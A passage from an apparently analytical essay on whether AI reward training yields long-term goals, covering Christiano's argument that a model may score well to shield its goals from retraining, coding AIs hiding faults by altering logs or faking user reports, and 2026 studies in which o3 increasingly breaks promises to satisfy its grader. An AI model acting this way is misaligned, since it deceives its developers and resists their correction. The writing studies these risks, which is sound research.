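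Much of Barak and Edelman's optimism rests on tasks of this kind. They say a software developer or a bridge designer has short-term goals in the sense that others can judge the finished product on its own merits, whereas a national leader's strategy can't be judged with confidence until people have carried it out. They expect most of AI's usefulness to come from systems that make the first kind of product, partly because such products are easy to grade in training. They write that these systems could still be dangerous in other ways but "cannot by design have any long-term goals".

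The phrase "by design" is too strong, because designers don't set the goals that training produces. When people judge software on its own merits, a model could earn the same grade whether it cares about the software, the grade, or something years away that good software helps it get. Barak and Edelman do establish that short, gradable tasks don't require long-term goals. That is a good reason to doubt that training must produce such goals, but the argument from long-range planning depends only on training allowing them.

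Jessica Taylor, who has written on why aligning AI may be difficult, gives a different reason to expect goals to spread beyond the task. She agrees that short problems reward thinking about short-term consequences and long problems reward thinking about long-term ones. Proving Fermat's last theorem needs almost no attention to the outside world, for instance, while exploring space requires trade-offs across a large part of it. But she thinks that even an AI that only solves abstract problems could come to care about the world, in these steps:

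1. To solve many kinds of problem, the AI learns general methods, such as ways of deciding what to explore.
2. It also learns about where its problems come from, because that helps it predict what a good answer looks like. This leads it to model the people and the world behind the data.
3. It may then apply its general methods to that world as well as to the problems.

An AI mathematician might, for example, come to pursue a sense of beauty or power that it picked up from mathematics, even outside mathematics. Taylor calls this speculative. She compares the AI to animals bred to solve problems, which would surely want things besides solutions, but she says the comparison is poor for most current AI. Gradient descent directly shapes a network to perform well on the problems, whereas breeding works through survival.

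The doubtful step is from modelling the world to caring about it. Training pushes an AI to predict its surroundings if that raises its score, but to change them only if that raises its score too. Taylor thinks an agent with broader aims would probably solve its problems less well than one that cared only about them, but she argues that the broader agent might still be simpler and easier for training to find. This argument has the same uncertainty as the stamp collector example. Simplicity would have to outweigh the loss in performance, and nobody has measured either.

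### What training leaves in place

Methods that borrow from evolutionary biology make the last premise more precise. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes the training of a language model, gives a formula for how reward training changes the frequency of a behaviour. Under GRPO, the behaviour's log-weight, a measure of how strongly the model tends towards it, changes in each batch by:

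learning constant × share of attempts that show the behaviour × their average advantage

The advantage is the credit that GRPO gives an attempt, divided by the spread of scores in its group. If a behaviour brings no advantage, the formula produces no change. This matches the premise that training does not change a target that doesn't lower the score.

The formula also shows that training can be slow to remove a behaviour that lowers reward. If the behaviour appears in half of all attempts, training weakens it 500 times as fast as one that lowers reward equally but appears in one attempt in 1,000. If it never appears in training, the formula gives no change, so training can't act on a willingness to make sacrifices if that willingness never shows in behaviour.

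*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses a related tool, the Price equation, which biologists developed to describe how selection changes the average level of a trait. In a small demonstration, the policy is a table of probabilities for a few actions. Each action has a hidden quality that determines its reward, and a trait that correlates with quality but doesn't affect the reward. Training with GRPO made the trait more common when it accompanied high reward and less common when it accompanied low reward. A trait can therefore spread without helping to earn reward. A long-range goal might spread the same way if it happened to be common in high-scoring attempts.

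Training doesn't protect neutral traits, however. Language models use the same parameters for many purposes, so updates that improve something else can weaken or strengthen a goal that contributes nothing to performance. The claim that training doesn't remove such a goal is true only in the sense that training doesn't select against it. Anyone who argues that the goal will last through millions of updates has to explain why training would keep it.

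The usual objection is the stronger claim that training selects against far-reaching goals by making any action that gives up reward less likely. The stamp collector that spends today's last hour arranging tomorrow's delivery collects fewer stamps today than one that spends the hour buying some. Even an agent that never acts on its distant goal may lose some reward by spending time thinking about it. On this view, distant goals survive only if they have no influence on the agent.

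But an agent could pursue a distant goal by performing well now. Suppose an AI has a long-term goal and understands that training changes models that score badly. Christiano points out that, for many such goals, the AI would want its future self to keep the goal, so it would try to get the lowest loss it can so that gradient descent won't change the goal. The goal doesn't worsen its training performance and now helps to explain its good score, which is the reason, missing before, that training would preserve the goal. Christiano adds that a very wide range of long-term goals would lead to good performance in this way, while only a narrow range of short-term goals would lead to good performance, those that amount to getting a low loss.

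Suppose the stamp collector has come to want only blue stamps. If it cares only about today's blue stamps, it ignores the other colours and scores poorly. If it cares about blue stamps for all time and understands its training, it collects every colour for now so that it can collect blue ones freely later. Training could therefore improve its score by extending its goal further into the future, without making it care about the other colours. Whether training would do this or make it care about every colour depends on which change is easier to make in the network, and either could be.

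Hubinger adds a counting argument, which *Two Tales of AI Takeover* summarizes. Almost any misaligned long-term goal could motivate good behaviour in training, but an AI that values what people value needs one specific goal, so there are far more ways to end up with a misaligned one. But this argument gives every goal equal weight, and training is not equally likely to reach each of them. A language model starts reward training with extensive knowledge of ordinary human aims and of what instructions mean, which makes some goals much easier to reach than others.

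Christiano's version also requires the agent to know that it is in training, have a goal stable enough to protect, and work out that good performance protects it. One reply was that this puts the agent at a disadvantage, because it has to reason its way to good performance, by default within each episode, while an agent that wants to do the task can learn directly, over many episodes, how to do it well. Another reply was that a network's behaviour might come from a mixture of rules of thumb and smaller aims, with no single objective to protect. Christiano called the argument speculative but plausible. He put the chance at perhaps 25% that the problem it describes would become serious soon enough to matter and would resist simple attempts to fix it.

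The reply does answer the claim that training removes every far-reaching goal. If an agent's distant goal and its reward never conflict in training, or if the agent always judges that earning the reward serves the goal better, it never gives up reward for the goal, so training has nothing to penalize. Far-reaching goals are therefore possible, but this gives no reason to think they are the usual result, since an agent that just wants to do the task well would behave the same way.

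### How correcting mistakes could lengthen goals

Christiano's other reply to Barak and Edelman is that developers could lengthen an AI's goals themselves while trying to fix a problem, so it doesn't depend on a long-range goal getting through training by accident. Suppose a company trains an AI to write code and scores it by running the code, checking how much memory and computing time it uses, and reading what users report in the first hour. This scoring favours good code, but it also favours code that hides signs of trouble, for example by altering logs or faking user reports.

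Weeks later, the company discovers some of this tampering, labels those cases as bad, and trains the AI on them. The AI might learn not to tamper, or it might learn to avoid only the tampering that the company would notice within a few weeks. The second lesson requires it to care about what happens weeks later, although the task still takes an hour. If the company keeps training on the tampering it discovers, the only tampering left will be the kind it never catches.

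The change can also happen without further training on the bad cases. Christiano imagines that 95% of AI systems have short-term goals and 5% have long-term ones. If the 95% tamper whenever doing so benefits them quickly, and the company stops using the systems it catches, the company will select the 5%. His "wild" guess was a 40% chance that tampering would become a significant problem if developers kept using roughly the methods of the time.

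In this case, training does respond to later consequences, so the incentivized episode has become longer than the task. The case is therefore a stronger reply to Barak and Edelman than to someone who only doubts that goals spread by themselves. It shows that "short-term AI" can stop being short-term without anyone deciding to change it.

Barak replied that one AI need not do the whole job. Separate systems could propose a feature, write it, test it and measure the results, each with its own clear metric, and the company could stop training them once they were in use. Christiano also expected this division of labour, but he doubted that it would be enough if the systems knew far more than the people judging them. He compared the situation to laypeople trying to settle a dispute between senior engineers who care only about how they look today. Another objection was that a company whose AI fakes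 its records will suffer for it, as it would with a dishonest employee, and so has reason to solve the problem properly. That is plausible when the damage falls on the company and comes to light, but this incentive helps less if a quick fix makes the visible cases go away.

### What reward training instils

Until 2026, most of this debate relied on thought experiments. Some studies now test whether reward training changes a language model's goals. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model does what it believes will be rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. A model that aims to satisfy the grader and one that aims to do what its developers intend will behave alike as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, so the researchers created cases where the grader's rewards and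 the developers' intentions differ.

Researchers fine-tuned two copies of the same model on invented documents. For one copy, the documents implied that the grader rewards completing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. For the other, they implied the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to their supervisor. The more the copies differ in behaviour, the more the model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader. The researchers trained these beliefs into the model because a capable model that read them in a prompt might find them implausible or recognize a test.

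They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reward-training run aimed at capabilities, without any safety training.

| Version of o3 | Breaks its promise if it believes the grader rewards finishing | Breaks its promise if it believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

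The late version was already breaking its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents. Teaching it that the grader rewards finishing hardly changed its behaviour, but teaching it that the grader rewards honesty changed it a great deal. Højmark and colleagues suspect that both sets of documents also made honesty more prominent in general, since both lowered the earlier version's rate, so the difference between the two copies is more informative than either copy's rate alone.

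The same trend appeared on average across 14 coding evaluations, where the beliefs concerned harmless style choices, such as which quotation marks to use. Later versions sided more with the grader against users or developers. Behaviour changed comparatively little over training when the conflict was between two other parties. In a separate experiment, the researchers compared the open model gpt-oss-120b with a copy that had been taught to cheat on tests for reward. The average shift towards the grader was 33 percentage points in the original and 86 in the copy.

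Reward training doesn't have to make a model aim at reward, but it seems to have pushed o3 in that direction. Højmark and colleagues accept Turner's point that a model can earn high reward without representing reward at all, and they count behaviour as evidence that a model aims at reward only if it depends on beliefs about the grader. The late version of o3 had such beliefs and acted on them, so habit alone can't explain what it did.

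The effect may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026), a student on a training course, tried the method on Olmo 3 and didn't find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published versions from before and after its reward training. A negative result for one model casts little doubt on what happened in o3, but it suggests that the effect depends on how, or how much, a model is trained.

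Variety in training may be one of the conditions. *Physics of RL* explores this in a mathematical toy model in which reasoning about reward competes with behaviours that earn reward without such reasoning. Training strengthens a habit suited to one environment only in that environment, but it can strengthen reasoning about what the grader rewards in all of them. In the model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still become dominant if training is varied enough. Each time its starting probability falls by a fixed factor, the variety needed grows by roughly a fixed factor.

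Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, turns such arguments into a general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It expresses the training pressures that make a trait more or less common as measurable quantities, and the team checked it on several kinds of reward training. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking. This is a possible explanation for the growth in reward-seeking measured in one training run.

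Neither of them shows a goal that extends past the episode. Højmark and colleagues distinguish a terminal reward-seeker, which wants the grader's approval for its own sake, from an instrumental one, which wants approval to protect something else, such as its future influence. Only the instrumental kind would need a goal beyond the episode, but their measure doesn't separate the two because both follow the grader. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes the classic reward-seeker as a model that "wants high reward on the current episode", which is a within-episode goal. The post adds that some related motives are at least about as plausible and carry different risks. If one of these were a model's desire to keep its own traits through training, it would extend past the episode, but the o3 results don't show whether the model had that desire.

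The account of why traits spread has the same gap. Pleasing the grader is useful in every environment, whether the model does it for the approval itself or to protect a goal that lies years away. More varied training environments would therefore favor both motives over narrow habits, but wouldn't favor one motive over the other. If anything did, it would be how common each motive was to begin with and how much the extra reasoning required by a distant goal reduces reward.

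Changing a model's beliefs about its future might distinguish these motives better than changing its beliefs about the grader. Researchers could teach one copy of a model that developers will keep training and using it after the task, and another copy that developers will delete it, while both believe that the grader will still score this attempt. A model that wants the score for its own sake should follow the grader in both cases. A model that follows the grader to protect a later goal has much less reason to do so if it expects to be deleted. Højmark and colleagues note that their method of changing beliefs could be used to study other dispositions, and this test would apply it directly to goals beyond the episode. A model could still behave the same way in both cases for other reasons, such as doubting the documents used to teach it, so the researchers would also have to check that it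 believed them.
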